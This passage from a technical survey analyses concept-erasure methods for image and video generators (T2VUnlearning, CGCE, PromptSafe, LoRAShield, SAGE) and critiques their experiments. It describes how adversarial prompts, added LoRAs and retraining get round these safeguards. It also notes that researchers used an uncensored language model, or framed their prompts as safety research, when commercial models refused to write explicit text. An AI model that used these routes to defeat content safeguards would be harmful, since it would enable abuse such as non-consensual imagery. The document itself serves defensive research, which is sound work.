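Wording is a bigger problem for video generators, because many of them use a language model to expand the user's request into a long, detailed scene description before generating anything. Ye, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *T2VUnlearning* that a model edited to remove "beagle dog" still produced accurate beagles when the prompt put the dog on a grassy lawn.

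The method uses ESD's negative guidance to train small adapters inside the video model. An uncensored version of the language model LLaMA 3 writes descriptions of varied scenes that include the target concept. The original video model then generates partly denoised videos from these descriptions, and the adapters train on those videos instead of on ones generated from the concept name alone.

Ye and colleagues switched the augmentation off to measure its effect on HunyuanVideo, an open video model. The unedited model showed nudity in 78.08% of frames. Editing the model without augmentation lowered this to 50.69%, and the full method to 12.73%. A score for drawing harmless objects hardly changed (86.23 without augmentation, 87.00 with it).

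The effect is large, but the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of length and context. The augmented prompts are also longer and richer in context, and the experiment had no control such as one long scene repeated throughout training. The test prompts also came from the same kind of language-model rewriting as the training prompts, which favours the augmented version. The full method did well on other prompts too, lowering the share of frames with nudity from 69.85% to 20.71% on a set of short attack prompts and removing over 80% of the detections on prompts written by people. Ye and colleagues did not test the version without augmentation on either set.

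### CGCE: a thousand matched pairs

Nguyen and Patel (2025), in *CGCE*, used varied text to train a detector without changing the generator's weights. Language models including Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 1,000 pairs of prompts for each concept. In one pair for Van Gogh's style, both prompts describe a man cooking in a kitchen, but one asks for the style of Picasso and the other for the style of Van Gogh.

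A small classifier learns from the embeddings of these pairs to estimate the probability that a prompt contains the target concept. If the estimate for a user's prompt is above 0.5, the program changes the prompt's embedding step by step to lower the estimate, then passes the result to the image model. Harmless prompts below the threshold go through unchanged. This method does not edit the image model itself, so anyone who has the model's files can leave the classifier out, just as they could with Stable Diffusion's original image filter.

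The classifier recognised 99.22% of more than 3,000 unsafe test prompts and wrongly flagged 7.18% of harmless captions. For a test of indirect requests, Gemini wrote 100 stories of about 60 words that suggest nudity without using any explicit term. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity for 31% of them and the newer model FLUX for 78%. With CGCE, these rates fell to 0% and 8%. With EraseFlow, which fine-tunes the model, they were 0% and 15%. Gemini also wrote part of the training data, so the stories may resemble it more than real users' prompts would.

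How much of this comes from variety is unknown. Nguyen and Patel varied the size of the correction steps, the weighting of individual tokens and the detection threshold, but they did not train on fewer pairs or on more uniform ones.

The instructions they gave the language models also suggest that the pairs are less varied for some concepts than the number 1,000 implies. For nudity, the unsafe prompt had to contain sexual content, in any wording. For churches, the unsafe prompt had to contain the word "church" and the safe prompt had to avoid it. One of the safe examples describes a tall building with a bell tower. A thousand such pairs vary the scene a great deal, but the unsafe prompts always use the same word for the concept. A classifier trained on them could do well by recognising that word, and it may even learn that an indirect description of a church is safe.

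### PromptSafe: rewriting harmful prompts

*PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) started with existing harmful prompts in four categories: sexual, violent, political and disturbing. GPT-4o rewrote each as a safe prompt with otherwise similar content. A rewrite stayed in the training set only if its CLIP similarity to the original was at least 0.7 and the picture it produced passed a safety checker. This left 572 pairs.

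The pairs train a "soft prompt", a learned vector that the program places in front of the user's text. The loss has two terms, both averaged over the pairs. When the soft prompt is added to a harmful prompt, the first term pulls the denoiser's prediction towards the one for the safe rewrite and away from the one for the harmful prompt alone. The second term penalises any change the soft prompt makes to the prediction for the safe rewrite. At generation time, a second network estimates how harmful the user's prompt is and scales the soft prompt accordingly, so that it barely affects ordinary requests.

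PromptSafe cut the average share of unsafe pictures across the four categories from 38.19% to 2.36%, compared with 6.22% for PromptGuard, an earlier soft-prompt method that trains on pictures as well as text. Across five kinds of harm missing from PromptSafe's training data, including self-harm and hate, the share fell from 14.5% to 2.0%. In a separate test, an attacker who could tamper with the text embedding to fool the second network raised the unsafe share from 6.25% to 11.00%.

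Jing and colleagues did not test variety separately either. Their comparison with PromptGuard changes the type of data, the loss and the scaling at once. A good set of pairs is evidently not enough if the loss gives it little influence. In their most informative ablation, which varied the balance between the two loss terms, 66.5% of pictures for sexual prompts were still unsafe when blocking had little weight, and only 1.0% were when it had a heavy weight.

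### Where augmentation goes wrong

Some words have several senses. "Bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and CRCE's dataset has to specify which sense applies. "Nude" can also mean a lipstick colour. The text encoder can't distinguish these senses from the word alone, so an edit trained on the bare word may remove both. Putting the word in a sentence helps, provided the edit acts on a vector that reflects the context.

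A list also omits any terms that its writer, whether a person or a model, didn't think of. TRCE asked GPT-4o for words and phrases to put on a filter list, and this request is likely to return the terms a moderator would think of first. Slang, deliberate misspellings and words from other languages are easy to miss, and the image model may still interpret some of them correctly. Commercial language models may also tone down explicit text or refuse to write it. This is presumably why Ye and colleagues used an uncensored model, and why Nguyen and Patel began their instruction for nudity by explaining that the prompts are for safety research.

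Adding more variants also catches more harmless concepts. In the two-dimensional example, a harmless concept at (0.6, 0.6) is 0.72 from the target and outside its radius, but only 0.22 from the synonym, so the second centre covers it. Erasure can also damage the context in which a concept appears. Ye and colleagues warn that a model trained to forget beagles on grassy lawns may forget lawns as well. They therefore confined the adapters' changes to the part of the picture where the concept appears, and they trained the model to keep drawing a related concept, such as "person" when erasing nudity. Without the training on a related concept, the score for harmless objects fell from 87.00 to 68.37. Without the confinement, it fell to 81.84, but nudity dropped to 0.45% of frames, so some of the protection for harmless content weakens erasure.

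An object can be described indirectly in any number of ways, and an edit blocks wordings used in training better than new ones. With CRCE, the erased object appeared in 12.81% of pictures for synonyms used in training and in 26.31% for new ones. Training on some synonyms therefore gives only partial protection against others.

However, a description is only dangerous if the image model can draw the intended subject from it. Even before any edit, Stable Diffusion drew a recognisable celebrity for only 17.94% of CRCE's held-out descriptions, compared with 90.90% when the prompt gave the name. Finding the dangerous descriptions requires testing them on the image model, so a language model that writes variants from general knowledge cannot identify them. It also cannot list the unreadable prompts that an attack algorithm finds by probing the edited model.

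## LoRAShield: both techniques in one edit

A word list can include synonyms that lie far from the target, and a search can find inputs that nobody would think to write down. LoRAShield (Chen and colleagues, first posted in July 2025 and published at the data-mining conference KDD in 2026) combines the two in one edit of the shared LoRA. The edit takes about 14 seconds.

### How people misuse a harmless LoRA

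If an actress shares a LoRA of herself so that advertisers can use her likeness, anyone who downloads it can put "nude" in the prompt and get fake explicit pictures of her. The explicit content comes from the base model (the full image model that the LoRA customises), and the LoRA adds only her face.

Chen and colleagues tried this on Civitai's online generator and found that harmless LoRAs could still produce content that the site says it prevents. Civitai describes one of its safeguards in a public code repository. The company trains small erasure adapters called SPMs, one per concept, then merges them and applies the result to its generator. *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced SPMs. A safeguard on the website doesn't affect files that people download and run on their own computers.

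To check LoRA files, platforms typically rely on model cards, tags, user reports and inspection of outputs, according to *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026; CSAM is child sexual abuse material). A legitimate portrait LoRA would pass most of these checks because there is nothing wrong with the file. The law addresses some of the pictures made with such files. The TAKE IT DOWN Act in the United States covers non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, and the EU AI Act has transparency rules for deepfakes, as *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) notes.

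With LoRAShield, the owner tells the platform which concepts the LoRA must not produce, and the platform edits the file before publishing it. This assumes the owner is honest. Some uploaders hide a real person's likeness or explicit content in a LoRA, and they would not ask for an edit.

For privacy reasons, the platform never sees the owner's training pictures, so the edit has to work without them. It also has to run automatically and use little computing power, since thousands of LoRAs may arrive in a short time. The attacker has the edited file and controls every setting during generation, but doesn't have the original LoRA or the training pictures. Chen and colleagues also assume that the attacker wants good pictures that match the prompt.

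### Cancelling the base model's response

In each cross-attention layer, LoRAShield works on the matrices that produce keys and values. Call the base model's matrix $W_0$ and the LoRA's correction $\Delta W$. Whoever generates the picture chooses a strength $\alpha$, and the layer then uses $W_0 + \alpha\Delta W$. The edit replaces $\Delta W$ with a new correction $\Delta\hat W$ that minimises

$$L_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert (W_0 + \alpha\Delta\hat W)\,c - (W_0 + \alpha\Delta W)\,c_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2$$

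where $c$ is the embedding of the target concept and $c_{\text{safe}}$ is the embedding of something harmless. In words: given "nude", the layer with the edited LoRA should output what the layer with the original LoRA would output for, say, "clothed".

Suppose that, for one number in that output, the base model contributes 0.7 for "nude" and the LoRA adds 0.1, for a total of 0.8, while the total for "clothed" is 0.2. The base model's 0.7 cannot change, so the edited LoRA has to contribute −0.5 to bring the total for "nude" down to 0.2.

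The edited LoRA therefore has to cancel the base model's learned concept of nudity, which it can do only while it is active. At half strength, the LoRA contributes −0.25 and the output is 0.45, so some of the concept returns and the likeness weakens.

A second term penalises any change to the LoRA, to keep its ordinary uses intact:

$$L_{\text{pre}} = \lVert \Delta\hat W - \Delta W\rVert^2$$

The full loss is $L_{\text{align}} + \eta L_{\text{pre}}$, where $\eta$ sets the balance.

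So far LoRAShield is close to UCE, but it penalises change in general, whereas UCE protects a list of named concepts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these two terms alone block the concept only when the prompt uses the exact word.

### A search that shifts the weights

To cover other wordings, Chen and colleagues assume that the embeddings of a concept's synonyms all lie within some distance $\gamma$ of one another. They draw a ball of that radius around the target and look for the edit that does best at the worst point in the ball:

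$$\min_{\Delta\hat W}\;\max_{\lVert c'-c\rVert\le\gamma}\;\lVert (W_0 + \alpha\Delta\hat W)\,c' - (W_0 + \alpha\Delta W)\,c_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2$$

The assumption is almost trivial, because any finite list of synonyms fits inside some ball. To be useful, the ball must also exclude harmless concepts, but the distances between "dog", "guide dog" and "cat" suggest that it may not. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues concede that the assumption is not sound and give this as their reason for adding semantic augmentation.

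The formula also has the plain min-max form, so its worst point need not be one that brings the concept back.

But LoRAShield never carries out this search. Chen and colleagues consider it too slow and look instead for the most damaging small shift $\delta_w$ in the weights:

$$\min_{\Delta\hat W}\;\max_{\lVert\delta_w\rVert\le\tau}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert (W_0 + \alpha\Delta\hat W + \delta_w)\,c - (W_0 + \alpha\Delta W)\,c_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2$$

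The embedding $c$ is now fixed. Chen and colleagues say this version implicitly covers the variations inside the ball. They describe $\gamma$ as a fixed, empirical value but never state it, and the algorithm uses only the radius $\tau$, which they set to 0.00001.

Research on adversarial training gives some support for shifting the weights instead of the inputs. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, found that shifting the weights during adversarial training makes networks more robust, but they shifted the inputs as well. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that shifting only the weights can notably improve robustness to altered inputs. This is plausible in a deep network, because a change in an early layer alters what every later layer receives. The analogy is weaker for LoRAShield,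 because its matrices receive the text embedding directly, with no edited layer before them.

Because these matrices are linear, one can work out what the swap does. Take a single target embedding and $\alpha = 1$, and let $r$ be the remaining error, meaning the current output for $c$ minus the safe output. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is $2rc^T$. LoRAShield multiplies the gradient by $\tau$ to get the shift, so $\delta_w = 2\tau rc^T$, and with the shift in place the error becomes

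$$r + \delta_w c = (1 + 2\tau\lVert c\rVert^2)\,r$$

The error grows by a constant factor and keeps its direction, so the next weight update has the same direction as it would have without the search, apart from a slightly different balance with $L_{\text{pre}}$. The factor is about 1.015 if the 768 numbers in an embedding are typically about 1 in size.

The two-dimensional example shows the difference from an ordinary search. A search over embeddings moves the embedding from the target (1, 0) to (1, 0.3), so the edit must account for the direction (0, 1). A search over weights leaves the embedding at (1, 0), so the edit never changes the response to (0, 1).

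The weight search has slightly more effect with several training embeddings, because a shift that increases the error for one embedding also changes the error for any other that overlaps with it. It still cannot add a direction that no training prompt contains. This description is less exact for real embeddings because Adam, the optimiser, rescales the update for each weight separately, but Adam does this with or without the search. LoRAShield's search therefore does not explore neighbouring wordings the way RACE's does.

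The weight search could still be useful when a LoRA is merged with another one. Merging adds a second matrix to the weights, and $\delta_w$ is a small matrix of this kind, so an edit that tolerates small shifts might survive merging better. Chen and colleagues did not test this separately.

### Synonyms in, antonyms out

New directions have to come from the word lists instead. Chen and colleagues ask a language model for five synonyms and five antonyms of the target concept. For "modern", for example, "contemporary" is a synonym and "archaic" is an antonym. In the loss, the synonyms' embeddings replace $c$ and the antonyms' embeddings replace $c_{\text{safe}}$.

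The stated reason for the antonyms is that contrasting terms define the boundaries of the concept. In the formula, though, the antonyms determine what the layer should output instead, as in TRCE. If a concept has no usable opposite, LoRAShield uses the embedding of an empty prompt, which suppresses the concept without steering the picture towards anything in particular.

The loss averages over both lists. If the program pairs synonyms and antonyms at random, the best output for any synonym is the average of the five antonyms' outputs, so one badly chosen antonym shifts the target output for every blocked prompt. LoRAShield also doesn't search for the worst wording, as it does for the worst weights, because it averages over the synonyms.

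Chen and colleagues describe a design in which the search handles small variations around each word, while the lists add distant synonyms and a safe target output. But the program searches over weights, so the edit's ability to handle different wordings probably comes mostly from the lists.

### The whole algorithm

Put together, the edit looks like this:

```
ΔŴ ← ΔW                          # start from the uploaded LoRA
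ask a language model for 5 synonyms and 5 antonyms
turn both lists into embeddings

repeat 10 times:
    δ ← τ · gradient of L_align with respect to the weights
    shift the weights by δ                     # search
    L ← L_align + η · L_pre, with the shift in place
    update ΔŴ to lower L, using Adam           # edit

compress ΔŴ to the LoRA's original rank
return the two thin matrices
```

The program updates the full matrix $\Delta\hat W$ instead of the LoRA's two thin matrices $B$ and $A$. The gradient for each thin matrix depends on the current values of the other, which Chen and colleagues argue can make training unstable.

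A full matrix would make the file much larger, so the last step compresses it. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, ordered from largest to smallest. LoRAShield keeps as many pieces as the original LoRA's rank $r$ and splits them into two new thin matrices:

$$\Delta\hat W \approx U_r S_r V_r^T, \qquad \hat B = U_r S_r^{1/2}, \qquad \hat A = S_r^{1/2} V_r^T$$

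No other matrix of rank $r$ comes closer to $\Delta\hat W$, and the error is the size of the largest piece left out.

Chen and colleagues report that the compression has little effect. This is believable for the likeness, since *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* finds that the leading pieces of a LoRA are enough to recover its training subject. Compression could do more damage to the part that blocks the concept if that part is small compared with the rest.

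The experiments used LoRAs of rank 128, which leaves plenty of room for both the likeness and the correction. In the first block of Stable Diffusion's denoiser, a LoRA of this rank has 139,264 parameters for $W_K$, more than half as many as $W_K$ itself. A LoRA of rank 4 would have to fit both into four rank-one matrices.

### Results for nudity, blood and ordinary pictures

Chen and colleagues tested two style LoRAs (3D rendering and pixel art) and two subject LoRAs (a cat and Donald Trump). They combined each with three base models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its popular variants DreamShaper and Realistic Vision. The target concept was "nude" for the style LoRAs and "bloody" for the subject LoRAs. For each combination, the language model Qwen-Plus wrote 50 prompts, and ten random seeds per prompt gave 500 pictures.

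The main measure is the CLIP score between the pictures and the target concept, so lower is better. Chen and colleagues compute it once for prompts with the target word and once for prompts that ask for the concept in other words. They call the second score the "In-domain Retain Score". The name is confusing because in *UnlearnCanvas* (2024), a concept-erasure benchmark, "in-domain retain accuracy" is measured on harmless prompts and should be high. For the style LoRAs, they add a nudity score from NudeNet, apparently the share of pictures it flags.

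The table shows the values before and after the edit.

| Base model | LoRA | CLIP, target word | CLIP, other words | Nudity |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Pixel art | 17.72 → 13.98 | 13.22 → 11.44 | 0.28 → 0.06 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 3D | 19.71 → 15.24 | 17.58 → 14.53 | 0.67 → 0.09 |
| DreamShaper | Pixel art | 19.30 → 12.93 | 14.61 → 10.68 | 0.55 → 0.09 |
| DreamShaper | 3D | 20.43 → 15.53 | 16.90 → 14.73 | 0.63 → 0.02 |
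| Realistic Vision | Pixel art | 20.41 → 13.20 | 14.56 → 10.88 | 0.59 → 0.09 |
| Realistic Vision | 3D | 20.38 → 16.55 | 17.35 → 14.73 | 0.74 → 0.13 |

The average nudity score fell from 0.58 to 0.08. The true score after editing may be even lower, because Chen and colleagues checked the images and found that NudeNet had wrongly flagged many from the edited LoRAs.

The CLIP score also fell for other wordings, though from a lower starting point, by an average of 2.9 points compared with 5.1 for the target word. Chen and colleagues give no separate nudity score for these reworded prompts. They also don't report checking whether the test prompts contain synonyms used in the edit, so some prompts may not be held out.

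For "bloody", the CLIP score is the only measure. With the cat LoRA on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score fell from 14.13 to 12.57 for the word itself and from 13.42 to 12.72 for other wordings. Chen and colleagues note that CLIP is insensitive to local changes in a picture, so it is hard to tell how much blood disappeared.

The method is motivated by the need to prevent explicit pictures of real people, but Chen and colleagues test this only in a case study. They downloaded a LoRA of a celebrity from Civitai, edited it and repeated a prompt that had produced explicit pictures. They report that the edit worked, but they give no numbers and, understandably, show no pictures.

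Ordinary pictures changed little. The CLIP score between harmless prompts and their pictures moved by at most 0.56 points, and in some cases it rose. Chen and colleagues also measured how far the edit changed the pictures, using FID and LPIPS, a score for how different two pictures look. For comparison, they generated a second set from the unedited LoRA with new random seeds. The edit changed the pictures less than new seeds did in all 12 combinations as measured by LPIPS, and in nine as measured by FID. The three exceptions were all cat LoRAs.

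This test is lenient because a new seed gives a different composition. A picture can change less than that and still lose something the user cares about. For example, no score measures whether a portrait LoRA still produces a good likeness.

Chen and colleagues did not run any other erasure method on the same LoRAs. They compare their method with earlier ones mostly in a table of ticks and crosses. At least one cross is questionable, because it marks SPM as needing data, while according to Civitai's repository SPM needs no extra text or images. UCE would have been a natural baseline, since one could apply it to the combined matrix $W_0 + \Delta W$, subtract $W_0$ from the edited matrix, and save the result as the new LoRA.

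An adapted version works with Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture. It compares the outputs of whole attention layers for random latents and can change any of the LoRA's weights in those layers. Chen and colleagues list scores only for the edited LoRAs, so the size of the improvement is unknown. They also blocked three concepts one after another (hair colour, a necklace and a head gesture) but show only sample pictures.

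### Do both techniques contribute?

Chen and colleagues switched the two techniques on and off for the 3D LoRA on DreamShaper:

| Search | Augmentation | CLIP, target word | Nudity |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| No | No | 14.60 | 0.02 |
| No | Yes | 14.55 | 0.00 |
| Yes | No | 14.53 | 0.00 |
| Yes | Yes | 14.20 | 0.00 |

LoRAShield concludes that each technique helps and that the combination works best, but these numbers support that only weakly. The plain edit already lowers the nudity score from 0.63 to 0.02, which leaves almost no room for improvement. Both techniques together lower the CLIP score by 0.40, while changing the language model that writes the word lists shifts it by as much as 2.29, from 13.23 with GLM-4.6 to 15.52 with DeepSeek V3.

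In the main results, the full method also has a CLIP score of 15.53 and a nudity score of 0.02 with the same LoRA and base model. That CLIP score is worse than the plain edit's in this table. Different seeds or settings may explain the gap, but it is more than twice the effect the ablation is supposed to measure.

A bigger problem is that the CLIP score in this test comes from prompts that contain the target word, while both techniques are meant to block other wordings. Testing reworded prompts and attack prompts would have been far more informative, because a plain edit should fail on them.

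Varying the strength of each technique is slightly more informative. As the number of synonyms and antonyms rose from 5 to 10, 15 and 20, the CLIP score fell from 15.53 to 15.07, 14.84 and 13.30. Doubling $\tau$ three times, from 0.000005 to 0.00004, gave scores of 15.55, 15.53, 14.26 and 14.48, with a slight rise at the last step. Longer lists seem to help, which agrees with the much larger effect in TRCE's experiments. But the nudity score stayed between 0.01 and 0.03 throughout, so the practical difference is small here.

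All of these figures come from one team. No independent replication is known as of October 2026, and no public code seems to be available.

### Attack prompts and added LoRAs

Chen and colleagues expect attackers to try carefully designed prompts or to add a second LoRA that restores the blocked content. They tested both attacks with the 3D LoRA on DreamShaper.

The prompts came from published collections, including 200 from SneakyPrompt, an attack that uses reinforcement learning to change tokens until a prompt gets past the safeguards, and 931 user-written nudity prompts from I2P. A third set comes from MMA-Diffusion, whose prompts evade filters while keeping the meaning of a request, and a fourth has 30 hand-written prompts. The appendix also lists 28 from UnlearnDiffAtk. Each prompt produced one image. Nudity scores were much lower with the edited LoRA than with the original, but Chen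 and colleagues give them only in a chart.

All of these prompts existed before the edit. The threat model gives the attacker the edited file, so the attacker could search for prompts that work against that particular LoRA, which is a much harder test. P4D, for example, succeeded far more often against AdvUnlearn when it could adapt to the edited model. LoRAShield reports no result for such an attack.

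For the other attack, Chen and colleagues added five popular LoRAs from Civitai, one at a time and at full strength:

| Added LoRA | Nudity, original | Nudity, edited |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| Clothing adjuster | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Background scenery | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Traditional Chinese clothes | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Pose | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Celebrity portrait | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Four of the five reduce nudity by themselves, so low scores with the edited LoRA are expected. Only the clothing adjuster increases it, and it raised the edited LoRA's score from 0.02 to 0.08. That is still low, but the clothing adjuster barely increased nudity with the original LoRA either. Chen and colleagues did not test a LoRA trained specifically on explicit pictures, which a determined attacker would probably choose.

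Such a LoRA would probably be a problem because merging adds the LoRAs' effects together. In the earlier example, the edit reduced the output for "nude" to 0.2. A second LoRA that adds 0.3 would raise it to 0.5, however well the platform edited the first one. The platform can't anticipate every LoRA someone might add.

### Fourteen seconds per LoRA

Across the 12 combinations, an edit took between 11.7 and 17.9 seconds and used about 0.23 GB of GPU memory. Memory use is low because the loss needs only the attention matrices and some text embeddings, so the denoiser never runs. The version for Stable Diffusion 3, which does process latents, takes 30 seconds and uses nearly 1 GB.

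Chen and colleagues compare this with about 6,100 seconds and 17.8 GB for ESD, and about 430 seconds and 5.1 GB for UCE. These baselines do a different job, because they edit whole models. A platform could edit its base model once, but it would have to run LoRAShield on every uploaded LoRA. At 14 seconds each, 100,000 LoRAs would take one GPU 16 days, which a large site could afford.

The baseline figures also seem to come from another paper. They match the rounded values in *UnlearnCanvas*, which lists 6,163 seconds for ESD and 434 for UCE. Lyu and colleagues report much lower times: 0.7 hours per concept for ESD (about 2,500 seconds) and 1.2 hours for their own SPM (about 4,300 seconds). The LoRAShield paper lists 29,700 seconds for SPM.

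Newer methods narrow the gap further. *Closed Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) describes editing a whole model in a few seconds, and Farashah and colleagues also train TEA in seconds. Yin and colleagues need four minutes per concept for S-GRACE, including a search over embeddings. LoRAShield is fast enough for its purpose, but it is no longer unusually fast.

### Other base models and retraining

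An attacker could load the edited LoRA into a different base model. Chen and colleagues see little danger in this because they assume that the attacker wants good pictures, and a LoRA works poorly with an incompatible model. They quote a warning from Civitai that such combinations may give worse results.

This argument is fair when someone uses a LoRA on a model from a different family, such as a Stable Diffusion 1.5 LoRA on Stable Diffusion 3, but it does not cover variants of the same base model. People routinely use LoRAs across variants of Stable Diffusion 1.5, such as DreamShaper and Realistic Vision. An attacker might well pick a variant tuned for explicit pictures.

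The edit depends on the base model because it cancels that model's response. If another base model contributes 0.9 for "nude" instead of 0.7, the edited LoRA's −0.5 leaves 0.4 instead of 0.2. The remaining protection depends on how similar the two models are.

Other methods have had mixed results when transferred to different models. Lyu and colleagues trained SPMs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and showed sample pictures in which they still worked on Realistic Vision and DreamShaper. AdvUnlearn's edited text encoder protected DreamShaper much less well than Stable Diffusion 1.5. LoRAShield could easily have been tested for transfer by editing a LoRA for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and using it to generate pictures with DreamShaper.

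Chen and colleagues accept that an attacker can get around the protection by retraining: generating ordinary portraits with the protected LoRA and training a new, unprotected LoRA on them. They reply that no defence is perfect, compare the situation to jailbreaks of language models, and say that they aim to make casual or large-scale misuse harder.

This seems right for casual misuse. Someone who downloads a LoRA and types a forbidden word will probably fail, and that may prevent a good deal of harm. But Chen and colleagues describe their attacker as "motivated and technically savvy", and such a person could train a new LoRA on pictures generated by the protected one. The extra effort would be modest, since Chen and colleagues trained their own LoRAs in only 500 steps. Those pictures also become more useful for training as LoRAShield gets better at preserving the likeness.

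## Adversarial search guided by meaning

LoRAShield gets its synonyms from word lists, and its search adds little to them. Three other methods guide the adversarial search without a synonym list, by measuring how closely two inputs are related inside the model. SAGE and S-GRACE take this measurement from CLIP's text encoder, while *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes it from the denoiser.

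### Searching outwards from the concept

Zhu and colleagues classify searches by direction. They describe RACE, Receler and AdvUnlearn as searching outside-in, starting from a randomly perturbed prompt and moving it towards the concept. SAGE searches inside-out, starting from a prompt that names the concept and moving away from it while trying to keep the edited model producing the concept.

RACE and AdvUnlearn also tie their searches to the concept. RACE starts from a random point within a small radius of it, and AdvUnlearn keeps the concept's own tokens in the prompt throughout. The larger difference is that RACE and AdvUnlearn accept any embedding that revives the concept, even one right beside the original word, whereas SAGE prefers a prompt that revives it from further away.

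Each search begins with a sentence template written by GPT-4, such as "An artwork by", followed by the concept's name. The program adjusts the embeddings of the template's words in 30 small steps and leaves the name unchanged. The search has no fixed radius.

Two similarities decide where the prompt goes. Call the starting prompt $p_0$ and the altered prompt $p$. Let $f_{\theta^*}$ be the original text encoder's summary of a whole prompt (CLIP's own pooled vector), and $f_\theta$ the edited encoder's. Then

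$$H_1 = \text{sim}\big(f_{\theta^*}(p_0),\, f_\theta(p)\big), \qquad H_2 = \text{sim}\big(f_{\theta^*}(p_0),\, f_{\theta^*}(p)\big)$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

The search tries to make $H_1$ large. A large $H_1$ means that the edited encoder turns the altered prompt into nearly the vector that used to stand for the concept. Since SAGE leaves the denoiser unchanged, the denoiser will probably draw the concept when it receives that vector. At the same time, the search tries to make $H_2$ small, so that the original encoder places the altered prompt far from the starting prompt. The search loss combines the two:

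$$L_{\text{attack}} = -H_1 + \frac{H_2}{H_1}$$

As an example with made-up similarities, suppose candidate prompt A has $H_1 = 0.9$ and $H_2 = 0.9$, so its loss is −0.9 + 1 = 0.1. Candidate prompt B has $H_1 = 0.8$ and $H_2 = 0.4$, so its loss is −0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3. The search picks B, which revives the concept almost as well as A but is much further from the starting prompt.

A search that used only $H_1$ would pick A, but training on A repairs a weakness close to the original wording and little else. A search that used only $H_2$ would pick a prompt C with $H_1 = 0.2$ and $H_2 = 0.1$. Neither encoder connects C with the concept any more, so training on it could erase something harmless. The full loss for C is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, the worst of the three.

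Dividing by $H_1$ makes the loss penalise drift more heavily. With the plain sum $-H_1 + H_2$, C would score −0.1 and beat A, which would score 0.

When training starts, the two encoders are identical, so $H_1$ equals $H_2$ and the loss is $1 - H_1$. This loss is lowest at the starting prompt, so the search cannot find a prompt with a lower loss. SAGE therefore uses plain ESD with the concept's name for the first 200 of its 1,000 training steps, which makes the encoders differ.

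### Training on the altered prompt

After each search, SAGE trains the text encoder with ESD's loss, replacing the concept's name with the altered prompt on both sides of the formula. The frozen model's predictions, which set the training target, therefore also come from the altered prompt.

This may work against the search. ESD moves the edited model away from whatever the original model would draw for the prompt. If $H_2$ is low, the original model may draw something other than the concept, and the edit moves the model away from the wrong thing. Kim and colleagues got worse results with RACE when they gave the frozen model the shifted embedding too. SAGE's prompts keep the concept's name, which probably stops $H_2$ from falling far. But Zhu and colleagues didn't report the similarities their searches reached or test a version that gives the frozen model the starting prompt.

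### How well SAGE erases

The main experiments erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. On the 4,703 I2P prompts, the detector found 303 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures, 34 after ESD, 6 after SAGE and 4 after AdvUnlearn. SAGE and AdvUnlearn perform almost equally well on this test.

The attack tests separate them more clearly. Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion write their prompts without access to the edited model. Ring-A-Bell averages the embedding differences between prompts with and without a concept, then uses a genetic algorithm to find tokens that express that difference. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk optimise prompts against the edited model. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for nudity.

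| Method | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SAGE | 9.15% | 9.86% | 2.81% | 0.50% |
| AdvUnlearn | 5.63% | 5.63% | 6.33% | 0.60% |
| RACE | 26.06% | 24.65% | 21.83% | 0.70% |
| RECE | 31.69% | 38.73% | 11.97% | 19.6% |
| Receler | 42.96% | 42.96% | 9.86% | 17.9% |

SAGE does best against attacks without access to the edited model, and AdvUnlearn does best against attacks with access. This is probably because AdvUnlearn's search compares the denoiser's predictions, as P4D does, whereas SAGE's search never runs the denoiser. Skipping the denoiser makes SAGE's search much faster, but the search can miss weaknesses that appear only in the picture. Zhu and colleagues emphasise the attacks without access because they need less computation and apply more widely. That emphasis is reasonable for a hosted service, but the P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk columns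 matter more for a model whose files are public.

SAGE also did well on the wider range of harmful content in I2P, which includes violence, self-harm and hate. A classifier marked 30.30% of the original model's pictures as inappropriate, compared with 5.19% after AdvUnlearn and 2.61% after SAGE. The paper did not report attack tests for these categories.

For artistic styles, Van Gogh was still among a classifier's top three predictions for 8% of pictures after SAGE, compared with 6% after AdvUnlearn, 14% after ESD and none after RACE. For Monet, the figure was 2% after both SAGE and AdvUnlearn. These prompts were not attacks either. However, SAGE damaged other artists' styles less.

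SAGE's text encoder also worked in other models on ordinary I2P prompts, reducing the number of exposed body parts by 86% in a version of DreamShaper, about 96% in two other variants of Stable Diffusion, and only 49% in the larger SDXL. SDXL has two text encoders, and Zhu and colleagues replaced just one. AdvUnlearn's encoder protected DreamShaper much less, but that test used an attack, so the results don't show which encoder transfers better.

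### Which part of the loss matters

Zhu and colleagues compared four versions of the search loss for nudity. "Exposure removed" is the drop in exposed body parts on the I2P prompts, and "ASR" is the attack success rate of Ring-A-Bell.

| Search loss | Exposure removed | ASR |
|---|---:|---:|
| $H_2$ | 85.81% | 30.99% |
| $-H_1$ | 93.73% | 7.04% |
| $-H_1 + H_2$ | 96.03% | 2.11% |
| $-H_1 + H_2/H_1$ | 98.01% | 2.81% |

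Both criteria contribute, as the made-up example suggests, but $H_1$ matters far more. The evidence for preferring the ratio to the plain sum is weak. The attack used 142 prompts, so the difference between 2.11% and 2.81% is the difference between three successes and four. Out of an original 303 exposed body parts, the ratio left 6 and the sum left 12.

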